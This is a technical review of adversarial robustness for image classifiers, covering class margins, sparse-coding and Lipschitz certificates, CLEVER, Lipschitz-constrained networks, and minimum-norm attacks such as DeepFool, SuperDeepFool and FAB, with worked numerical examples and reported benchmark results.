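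If every token of a document had a positive score margin, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token could reproduce the whole document given its opening. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured how many of 200 documents various models memorised. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%. Larger models come closer to a perfect fit, but even these two were far from it.

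### The distance between classes

On a data set without conflicts, the distance between examples of different classes limits how large the margins can be. Let Γ and Γ′ be the representations of two signals X and X′ from classes u and v. The gap f_u − f_v is at least O* at Γ and at most −O* at Γ′, so it changes by at least 2O* between them. It can change by at most φ(W)‖Γ − Γ′‖, and therefore

O*/φ(W) ≤ ‖Γ − Γ′‖/2.

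*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the corresponding point about whole networks. If two training examples of different classes are very close, the output of a network with no training errors must change steeply between them.

The limit is stricter for the stability theorem. Its condition allows only perturbations shorter than √(1 − δ_2k) O*/(2φ(W)), and by the restricted isometry property, √(1 − δ_2k)‖Γ − Γ′‖ is at most ‖X − X′‖. Together with the inequality above, this means the theorem can never guarantee stability to perturbations longer than a quarter of the smallest distance between two signals of different classes.

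Yang and colleagues measured that distance in pixel space. For each training image, they found the training image with a different label that was nearest in the ℓ∞ norm, leaving out the conflicting duplicates and a few very noisy images. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set, half that distance, and the largest perturbation that robustness tests usually allow.

| Data set | Smallest distance | Half | Usual test limit |
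|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Half the distance between classes matters because a classifier can achieve a margin that large. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If any two classes are at least 2r apart, an example that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. So the images do not rule out large margins, at least on these data sets.

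Most photographs are far apart in pixel space whether or not they show the same kind of thing, so the separation between classes does not show that they form distinct groups. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest one with another label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Even with random labels, half the smallest distance is 0.06, twice the usual test limit, so a classifier could fit meaningless labels with a margin of at least that size on every training image.

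By default, trained networks do not come close to these limits, and a perfect fit to the training data does not produce a useful margin. The clearest evidence is an ordinary network that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. It labelled every training image correctly, so its O* was presumably positive, but attacks of at most 0.031 reduced its accuracy to 0% on both training and test images. Every image it had classified correctly therefore had a decision boundary within 0.031, although the data would allow a distance of 0.106.

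### Signals outside the training set

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.19% of the 10,000 test images. O* is negative if it includes those images. The perfect-fit argument does not rule this out, because it applies only when training has fitted the network to every example in the set.

Margins enlarged by training may also fail to carry over to new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with adversarial training, about 91% of the training images kept their correct label under attack, but only 42% of the test images did. The network architecture is not the obstacle, since a network that also trained on the test images reached 99.99% accuracy on them under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses how much it depends on the amount of training data.

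New images can also differ systematically from the old ones. Kisel and colleagues found that ImageNet's training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, but its validation images show only kayaks. The smallest margin in the training set would then be a poor guide to the margins of new images, even if the network had not been fitted to the training images.

### Ideal representations and network features

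Romano and colleagues use the classifier to define the data. A signal belongs to class u if the classifier gives u the highest score on the signal's true representation Γ, so every signal is correctly labelled by definition, without any training. They accordingly describe O* as a margin of the data that no learning scheme can control. The success of CNN training concerns the scores of a learned network, so it cannot justify O* > 0.

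The definition doesn't guarantee a positive minimum margin either, because a sparse representation can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. In their synthetic experiments, Romano and colleagues had to create the minimum by discarding representations with small margins.

A classifier can give a signal one label when applied to its true representation and another when applied to the network's features. Suppose a dictionary has one atom, and two signals contain it, the first with coefficient 0.6 and the second with coefficient 1. The first signal belongs to class 2 and the second to class 1. A thresholding layer with β = 0.5 computes the features 0.1 and 0.5. If the network chooses class 1 whenever the feature exceeds 0.3, it labels both signals correctly, each with a gap of 0.2. The same rule applied to the true coefficients puts both signals in class 1, misclassifying the first, and O* is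 −0.3.

A different bias would fix this example, but no single bias would correct the scores for all signals. Thresholding lowers the coefficient of every active atom, so its effect on a score depends on which atoms are active and on their weights. For photographs, we also cannot measure O*, because nobody knows the true dictionary or whether an exact sparse representation exists.

### The encoder gap

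Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora give the main response to these problems in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*. They drop the assumption that signals come from a known sparse model, arguing that such assumptions are hard to satisfy or verify in practice, and instead use a condition that we can check for each input.

The classifier has one sparse coding layer followed by a linear classifier. The layer, or encoder, maps an input x to z(x), the basis pursuit solution for a learned dictionary D and an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ. Let r = x − Dz(x) be the residual. The inner product of an atom with r has absolute value exactly λ if the encoding uses the atom, and at most λ otherwise. The atom's slack is λ minus this absolute value, so an unused atom with a lot of slack is far from entering the encoding.

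Sulam and colleagues take the encoder gap τ_s(x) from Mehta and Gray (2013). It is the (s + 1)th smallest slack. All but s atoms have a slack of at least τ_s(x), so if τ_s(x) is positive, the encoding uses at most s atoms. For example, with three atoms of length 1, one along each coordinate axis, the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and λ = 0.5, the encoding is (0.4, 0, 0) and the unexplained part is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The slacks are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so τ₁ = 0.2 and τ₂ = 0.4.

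Let ρ(x) be the score margin of x, computed on z(x), and let η_s be the dictionary's restricted isometry constant for vectors with at most s non-zeros. The multi-class certificate is that no perturbation of Euclidean length at most ν changes the label if

ν ≤ min{ τ_s(x)/2, ρ(x)√(1 − η_s)/φ(W) }.

Only the first two steps of the proof differ from those of the stability theorem.

1. A perturbation of length ν moves the reconstruction Dz(x) by at most ν. This is a property of the minimisation problem and needs no assumption about the data.
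2. If τ_s(x) exceeds 2ν, the atoms outside a set of s remain unused after the perturbation. The old and new encodings therefore differ in at most s entries.
3. As before, the restricted isometry property limits how far the encoding moves, here to ν/√(1 − η_s), and this is too little for a rival class to overtake the true one.

The certificate is valid for any s, so we can choose the s that makes it largest. In the example, η_s is 0 because the atoms are orthogonal. If ρ(x) = 1 and φ(W) = 5, the certificate is 0.1 for s = 1 and 0.2 for s = 2. The stability theorem would give only 0.1 for the same O* and φ(W). Its factor of two is not needed here because the proof compares two outputs of the same encoder.

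The certificate also does not need a minimum over a data set. It uses the score margin of the individual input, on the features that the classifier uses, so an input with a tiny margin gets a tiny certificate without affecting the certificates of other inputs. When the true label is unknown, the lead of the predicted class can replace ρ(x). The certificate then guarantees that the predicted label is stable, but not that it is correct.

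The proof's inequalities support a slightly stronger result, in which τ_s(x) replaces τ_s(x)/2 in the certificate. Let v be the perturbation and Δ the change in the reconstruction. Sulam and colleagues show that ‖Δ‖² ≤ Δ·v. The unexplained part changes by v − Δ, whose squared length is ‖v‖² − 2Δ·v + ‖Δ‖², which is at most ‖v‖². Each slack therefore changes by at most ν, rather than 2ν. With this stronger certificate, s = 1 also gives 0.2 in the example.

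Sulam and colleagues describe the encoder gap as a milder assumption than the sparse model, because sparse signals have a gap automatically. For signals with at most k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, where μ is the dictionary's coherence, and noise of length e, they set λ = 4e and derive a gap of at least (4 − 7.5μ)e. But they omit the noise from the unexplained part and count the overlap with one atom of the signal instead of all k. Correcting both errors lowers the bound to (0.5 − 2.5μ)e. This is still positive if μ is below 0.2, so the claim holds for dictionaries with low coherence.

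### Certified accuracy on digits

To compute certificates, Sulam and colleagues replace η_s with an upper bound, the largest total overlap between one atom and any s − 1 others. They trained a model with 256 atoms on MNIST and calculated a certificate for each of 200 test images. The certified accuracy at radius ν is the share of images that the model labels correctly and whose certificate is at least ν.

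They plot this share against the radius and find it comparable to that of randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most frequent label. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which they set to 0.01%. The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little compute. With only 200 images, the standard error of a certified accuracy can reach 3.5 percentage points, so the comparison cannot detect small differences.

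The certified radii are small because no slack can exceed λ, which limits the certificate to λ/2. This limit is 0.1 for the model with λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for the one with λ = 0.3, where the theory scales inputs to length at most 1. Certified accuracy is zero beyond these radii, however large the score margins are. A larger λ raises the limit but makes the encoding coarser, which can reduce accuracy.

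MNIST is also a favourable case. Its images have 784 pixels, so 256 atoms can all be orthogonal, and the training procedure favours nearly orthogonal dictionaries. Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps on CIFAR-10 too, but reported certified accuracies only for MNIST. They warn that the conditions on coherence may become prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries, and leave multi-layer networks to future work.

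For the step from training data to new data they prove a separate bound, and here a minimum returns. The bound requires the smallest encoder gap over all the samples to exceed 2ν. It then limits the difference between the average loss under attack on the samples and on new data. For d input numbers, p atoms and m samples, the main term is at least

b √((d + 1)p log(3m/(2λ))/m),

where b is the largest possible loss. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, 256 atoms and λ = 0.2, this is about 6.6b. A difference between two losses can never exceed b, so at this scale the bound conveys no information. Certificates for individual test images do not depend on it.

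### A low quantile instead of the minimum

A simpler remedy is to ignore the worst few examples. In the three-class example, the points A, B, C and D are 0.8, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 from the nearest boundary. The minimum is 0.2, but three of the four points withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.6. Sulam and colleagues do something similar for data that no classifier separates perfectly. They choose a score margin that, say, 75% of validation examples reach, and derive a perturbation radius within which accuracy cannot fall below 75%.

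The defects that make O* useless have little effect on a quantile of the margins. The 831 conflicting duplicates in ImageNet affect at most 1.7% of the validation images, so they hardly change the tenth percentile. We can also estimate a quantile for unseen data. With 10,000 independent held-out examples, the measured share below any chosen margin is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. We can't estimate the minimum in a comparable way, because even if all 10,000 examples exceed some margin, up to 0.03% of new examples could still fall below it, by any amount.

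We lose the guarantee for every example. A statement about 95% of inputs offers little protection if an attacker can choose which input to alter, since the attacker will look for one of the other 5%. The exceptions may also be concentrated in one class. If that class makes up 5% of the data, all of its members could lie next to a boundary and the statement would still be true. The exceptions can also add up when a certificate has two conditions. If 5% of inputs lack the required encoder gap and a different 5% lack the required score margin, the guarantee covers only 90%.

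Using a quantile also doesn't help when a network's margins are small everywhere. When Yang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of size 0.031, it classified no test image correctly, so every quantile of the distance to the decision boundary is below 0.031. For their adversarially trained network, at most 42% of test images have a distance larger than 0.031, so the median is also below it.

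## Guaranteed lower bounds on the distance in deep networks

To certify a prediction, we need to bound how fast the scores can change as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant provides this bound for almost any network, whereas the encoder gap works only for sparse coding layers.

The score margin alone doesn't guarantee a minimum distance to the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. In a network with Lipschitz constant 1, it falls slowly enough to guarantee that the label doesn't change up to a distance of 0.24.

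### Three bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Lr. Suppose the score of the true class u exceeds the score of another class v by a gap g, and this gap has Lipschitz constant K as a function of the input. The input must then move a distance of at least g/K before the two scores can be equal. The three bounds below differ in how they obtain K.

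Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, start with the constant L of the whole network, treating its scores as one vector. A perturbation of length r changes this vector by some c with ‖c‖ ≤ Lr, and it changes the gap by c_u − c_v. For a given length of c, this difference is largest when the true class loses exactly as much as the rival gains and no other score changes. Each of the two scores then changes by Lr/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2Lr. The label is therefore safe up to a distance of

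score margin / (√2 L).

If L only limited each score separately, both scores could change by Lr at once, and the factor would be 2 instead of √2. For perturbations and scores measured in the ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues give the factor 2^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1). This factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1.

The second bound, also from Tsuzuku and colleagues, needs only the Lipschitz constant L_h of the features h(x). A perturbation of length r moves the features by at most L_h r. The label cannot change while this is smaller than the geometric margin in feature space, so it is safe up to

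min over v ≠ u of [f_u(x) − f_v(x)] / (L_h ‖w_u − w_v‖).

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, look only at the surroundings of x. Along a straight path from x, the change in the gap is the integral of its slope in the direction of travel. Within a ball of radius R around x, the gap therefore changes by at most the length of the path times the largest value of ‖∇f_u − ∇f_v‖ in the ball. For every R, the label is safe up to

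min{ R, min over v ≠ u of [f_u(x) − f_v(x)] / max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ R of ‖∇f_u(y) − ∇f_v(y)‖ }.

The guarantee cannot exceed R because the gradients outside the ball are unknown. A larger ball permits a larger guarantee but may contain larger gradients, so Hein and Andriushchenko use the R that gives the largest guarantee. For perturbations measured in another norm, the dual norm of the gradient difference replaces its Euclidean norm.

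For a linear classifier, the gradient difference is w_u − w_v everywhere, so R can be as large as we like and the bound equals the geometric margin, which is the exact distance. The second bound is also exact, since h(x) = x and L_h = 1. The first bound can be much smaller than the distance. In the three-class example, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, 3.92, and the first bound for example A is 0.18 instead of 0.8. Adding (−2, 0) to all three weight vectors lowers this bound to 0.16, although no boundary moves.

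The local bound is never smaller than the other two, because √2L and L_h‖w_u − w_v‖ are both upper bounds on the norm of the gradient difference everywhere. If we compute L as L_h times the spectral norm ‖W‖ of the last layer, the second bound is at least as large as the first, since ‖w_u − w_v‖ is at most √2‖W‖. With the exact L, the first bound can be larger than the second when the features vary mostly in directions that the last layer maps to zero.

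### A numerical case

Suppose a network computes the features

h(x) = (x₁ + max(0, x₁ − 1.5), x₂)

and then applies the linear classifier from the three-class example. The first feature has slope 1 up to x₁ = 1.5 and slope 2 beyond it, so L_h = 2. The input (1, 0) has the same features as example A, with a gap of 1 to class 2 and 4 to class 3.

| Bound | Calculation | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
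| Whole network | 1/(√2 × 2 × 3.92) | 0.09 |
| Features and weight differences | smaller of 1/(2 × 1) and 4/(2 × 5) | 0.4 |
| Local gradients | R = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True distance | | 0.8 |

The whole-network bound is the smallest because it combines the gap to class 2 with a slope that only class 3 approaches. The second bound uses the right weight difference for each rival class but assumes a slope of 2 everywhere.

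The local bound depends on the radius R of the ball around the input. Within a distance of 0.5, the slope is 1 and the quotients are 1 for class 2 and 0.8 for class 3, so only R limits the guarantee. A larger ball reaches the steeper region, where the gradient difference for class 3 is (8, −3). Its length is 8.54, which lowers the quotient to 0.47, so R = 0.5 gives the best bound. The steep region doesn't affect the true distance, because it lies to the right of the input and the nearest boundary lies to the left.

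### Computing the constant

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear or convolutional layer's constant is its spectral norm, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. The product is often far too large, because it is exact only if each layer stretches its input most in the direction in which the previous layer's output moves.

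Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of the argument loosens the bound. They compared an ordinary small network with one they had trained to have large certificates.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary network | Trained for certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Computed constant instead of the largest global slope found | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global slope instead of local slope | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local bound instead of the smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

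In the ordinary network, almost all the loss came from how the constant was computed, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. These factors are only estimates, because the search may have missed steeper places.

Their training method adds √2cL to the score of every rival class, where c is the desired distance, so an example counts as correct only if its certificate is at least c. The median certificate rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the attack DeepFool fooled the ordinary network with a median perturbation of 0.97. The method was less effective on a 16-layer network for SVHN, where the median certificate was about 0.03 and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%.

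A local constant is harder to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula for networks with one hidden layer, and note that the amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers because almost every path through the network has to be treated separately.

Randomised smoothing avoids calculating the network's Lipschitz constant. Let p_k be the probability that the network returns class k when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As Brau and colleagues explain, Ψ⁻¹(p_k) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any network. The difference between two classes' values then has constant 2/σ, which gives the standard smoothing certificate of (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_u) − Ψ⁻¹(p_v)), where u is the most probable class and v is the runner-up.

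### Estimating the local constant by sampling

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the local bound to ReLU networks and proposes estimating the bound's denominator instead of bounding it. The paper's method, CLEVER, computes a score for each rival class.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input and compute the norm of ∇f_u − ∇f_v at each.
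2. Keep the largest norm, and repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Extreme value theory predicts this shape for the maxima of many bounded random quantities, and the distribution has a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the score gap by it.

The smallest score over all rival classes estimates the guaranteed distance. The method is practical for large ImageNet networks, although it needs 512,000 gradients for every image and rival class. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072, while the strong Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack needed an average perturbation of 0.195.

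The estimate can be too high, in which case it isn't a lower bound. With the least likely class as the target, the CW attack reached that class at a distance smaller than the score for 25% of the images tested on Inception-v3, and for 4% on two other ImageNet networks.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gives an example in which CLEVER fails completely. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. This hardly changes its predictions, but the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network appears perfectly robust. A step function like this has no finite Lipschitz constant, which puts it outside CLEVER's assumptions. But replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the constant finite, and if the ramps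 are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

Goodfellow adds that rounding errors can have the same effect by turning very small gradients into zeros. CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that they designed the method for developers who know how their network processes its input. Such a developer can treat the staircase as the identity function when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with the runner-up class as the target. The average CLEVER score was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 when the network first reduced the colour depth to three bits, and 0.115 when it first applied JPEG compression, so masking the gradients no longer made the network look more robust. They also point out that CLEVER uses class scores rather than softmax probabilities,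 which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

This resolves the staircase example only when developers know which part of the network hides the gradients. The estimate is still not a guarantee, because a finite sample can miss a small steep region in any network. The excessive scores on Inception-v3 occurred without a staircase.

### Whether global constants are too loose

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global Lipschitz constant is unsuitable because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions alone determine its global constant, while a local constant can be small around the examples. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which they computed as the product of the layer norms.

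However, a robust classifier doesn't have to change sharply. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that if examples of two classes are always more than c apart, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that equals 1 on one class and −1 on the other. Dividing 1 by 2/c gives a certificate of c/2 for every example, the same distance Yang and colleagues achieve by choosing the class with the nearest member.

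Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove a similar result that starts from an existing classifier. If local constants certify a finite set of points at some distance, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and certifies them at the same distance with a global constant. Points with different labels must be more than twice that distance apart, so the new classifier can use a score that rises steadily with the distance from a boundary midway between the classes. They caution that training may not find such a classifier.

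Huster and colleagues trace the problem to using the product of layer norms as a bound on the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product is 2. They prove that in the ℓ∞ norm no ReLU network computes |x| with a smaller product. Functions that change direction more often require a larger product, and for sin x the required product is infinite. In their MNIST experiments, strengthening the penalty on the product eventually stopped increasing the certified distances, and adding layers helped little.

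They extend this limit to the Euclidean norm using the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖_∞, which fails for a matrix with a single column of ones. But a similar limit holds for the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) that ReLU layers with bounded norms cannot represent the absolute value with its full slope.

Anil and colleagues remove this obstacle by replacing ReLU with a function that sorts its inputs in small groups, which never increases distances. To compute |x|, a network can map x to (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and take the inner product with (1, −1)/√2. Each step has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. They prove that networks with this activation can approximate any function with a single output and Lipschitz constant 1, although the proof uses ℓ∞ constraints on the layers. Brau and colleagues cite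 a later result that ReLU networks with skip connections can also do this.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, address the related claim that networks with Lipschitz constant 1 are less expressive. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundaries. This doesn't enlarge any certificate, because the score gaps and the constant shrink by the same factor. They trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. They attribute the low accuracy of earlier networks of this kind mainly to the loss. Cross-entropy rewards large score gaps, which a small constant prevents, so the scores need a suitable multiplier inside the loss. With this adjustment, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

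With two classes, the certificate can be exact. Béthune and colleagues consider a score equal to the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has Lipschitz constant 1, and its absolute value is the true distance. It exists for every boundary, but computing it requires knowing the boundary.

The limitation is therefore practical, and training can reduce it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed a global bound of about ten million. For a network they trained to keep this bound low, the bound was 15.8, and the steepest slope they found was 11.0. Better calculations can also help. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports tightening a bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. Local constants may still have an advantage, since Leino and colleagues found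 an average local slope of only 3.7 in their trained network.

### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

Developers can build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the whole network's constant is at most 1, instead of measuring the constant after training. The best linear layers for this purpose have orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all distances. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them.

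- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but leaves them only approximately orthogonal.
- A formula can turn any matrix into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely.
- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third method in networks with up to two billion parameters. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

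Hu and colleagues compare their network with earlier ones, including BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and the certified accuracy at three Euclidean distances. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
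| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At the largest distance, the extra images raised certified accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, far more than the change of architecture did. Without them, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters had higher certified accuracy at that distance (45.9%) than the one with 256 million. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting.

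On ImageNet they trained separate networks for two distances.

| Network | Distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet with generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, an earlier network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On a subset of 400 classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But accuracy on unaltered images is still well below the 77.8% of the regularised Inception v3 network in the random-label experiments.

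The certified distances are small. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 108/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image changes each by about two of the 256 brightness levels. On ImageNet, an evenly spread perturbation of length 1 changes each number in a 224 by 224 pixel image by about two-thirds of a level. The data would allow much larger distances, because Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Some classifier could therefore certify all of these at a distance of 2.29. However, they expect their own construction to generalise poorly to new images.

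Language models and many recent image models pose a further difficulty because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network built on these layers, with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The last layer and the reliability of certificates

The two global bounds suggest different treatments of the last layer. Developers can limit the spectral norm of its weight matrix to 1, as in every other layer, and divide the score margin by √2. Limiting only the length of each weight vector to 1 would not justify the factor √2, because two opposite vectors of length 1 are a distance of 2 apart. The two bounds are equal if the weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1.

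Alternatively, developers can leave the last layer's weights free and divide each gap by L_h‖w_u − w_v‖. Multiplying all last-layer weights by a constant then leaves the certificate unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this version in their experiments. Leino and colleagues first add the separate constants of the two scores, then give a tighter version that uses the constant of the difference between the scores. Hu and colleagues likewise split a problem with N classes into N − 1 two-class problems and take the smallest certified distance.

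Any of these certificates can be wrong if the computed constant is too small. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified distance too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the software of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Methods that approach the spectral norm from above avoid the problem with the power method, but rounding errors elsewhere in the calculation can still invalidate a certificate.

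## Searching for the nearest boundary point and computing it exactly

Certificates give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a search gives an upper bound, because the boundary is no further away than any altered input that gets a different label. The two bounds can be far apart. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary network, the median size of the perturbations found by the attack DeepFool was about 80 times the median certificate.

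Any error in a distance found by search is an overestimate, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses such distances to compare a classifier's robustness on different groups of inputs. For each group, it counts the correctly labelled inputs whose distance exceeds a chosen threshold. These counts may be too high, and a group on which the search works badly will look more robust than it is.

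*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label, from fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, which search for an error within a chosen radius. A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the distance if we repeat it with different radii and keep the smallest radius at which it succeeds.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and applies the distance formula for linear classifiers, the score gap divided by the length of the weight difference. It starts from an image with label u and repeats three steps until the label changes.

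1. For every rival class v, compute the gap f_u − f_v at the current point and its gradient, ∇f_u − ∇f_v, which plays the role of the weight difference.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient. This gives the distance to each linearised boundary.
3. Move straight to the nearest linearised boundary.

The method then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, so that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, fewer than three rounds were usually enough.

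For a linear classifier, the first round gives the exact answer. For a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. For example, suppose a two-class network has the score gap

g(x) = 6 − 3x₁ − 4 max(0, x₂ − 0.5).

At the origin the gap is 6 and its gradient is (−3, 0), so DeepFool moves two units right to the boundary point (2, 0). The nearest boundary point is (0.96, 1.28), at a distance of 1.6. DeepFool misses it because the gap falls faster above x₂ = 0.5, which the gradient at the origin does not reflect.

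DeepFool also has no mechanism for moving back towards the original image. Each round starts from the current point, and the search ends at the first point with a new label, even if a smaller change to the image would also have changed the label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a network's robustness as the average ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's length. They compared DeepFool with the single-step attack FGSM.

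| Network | Data | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

FGSM's values are about 5 times DeepFool's for the first two networks and 25 times for GoogLeNet. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM had to use one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. FGSM also suits the ℓ∞ norm better than the Euclidean norm, and its ℓ∞ values for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were only two to three times DeepFool's.

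A crude search can also mismeasure changes in robustness. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, its robustness as measured by DeepFool fell in the first extra epoch. The FGSM estimates did not show this drop and later overstated the gains.

### SuperDeepFool and FAB

A smallest perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, meets it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked whether DeepFool's perturbations meet these two conditions. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, many still changed the label when shortened by several per cent. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary averaged only 0.14 (1 is ideal), compared with 0.89 for the much simpler LeNet.

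SuperDeepFool adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient difference w at that point, and replaces the perturbation r with its projection onto w,

(r·w/‖w‖²) w,

which is never longer than r. If the new perturbation is too short to change the label, DeepFool resumes from there. The average cosine on the 18-layer network rose to 0.72. In another CIFAR-10 test, the median perturbation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32.

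*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the FAB attack, which uses the original image throughout its search.

1. Like DeepFool, it finds the nearest linearised boundary from the current point.
2. It projects both the current point and the original image onto this boundary, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. DeepFool ignores the range during the projection and clips the pixels afterwards.
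3. It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, or slightly beyond it. The original image's projection gets a weight of at most 10%, because the linear approximation is only reliable near the current point.
4. If the label has changed, it records the new point, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues.

At the end, FAB searches the line between the original image and the best point found, in case a shorter step in the same direction is enough to change the predicted class.

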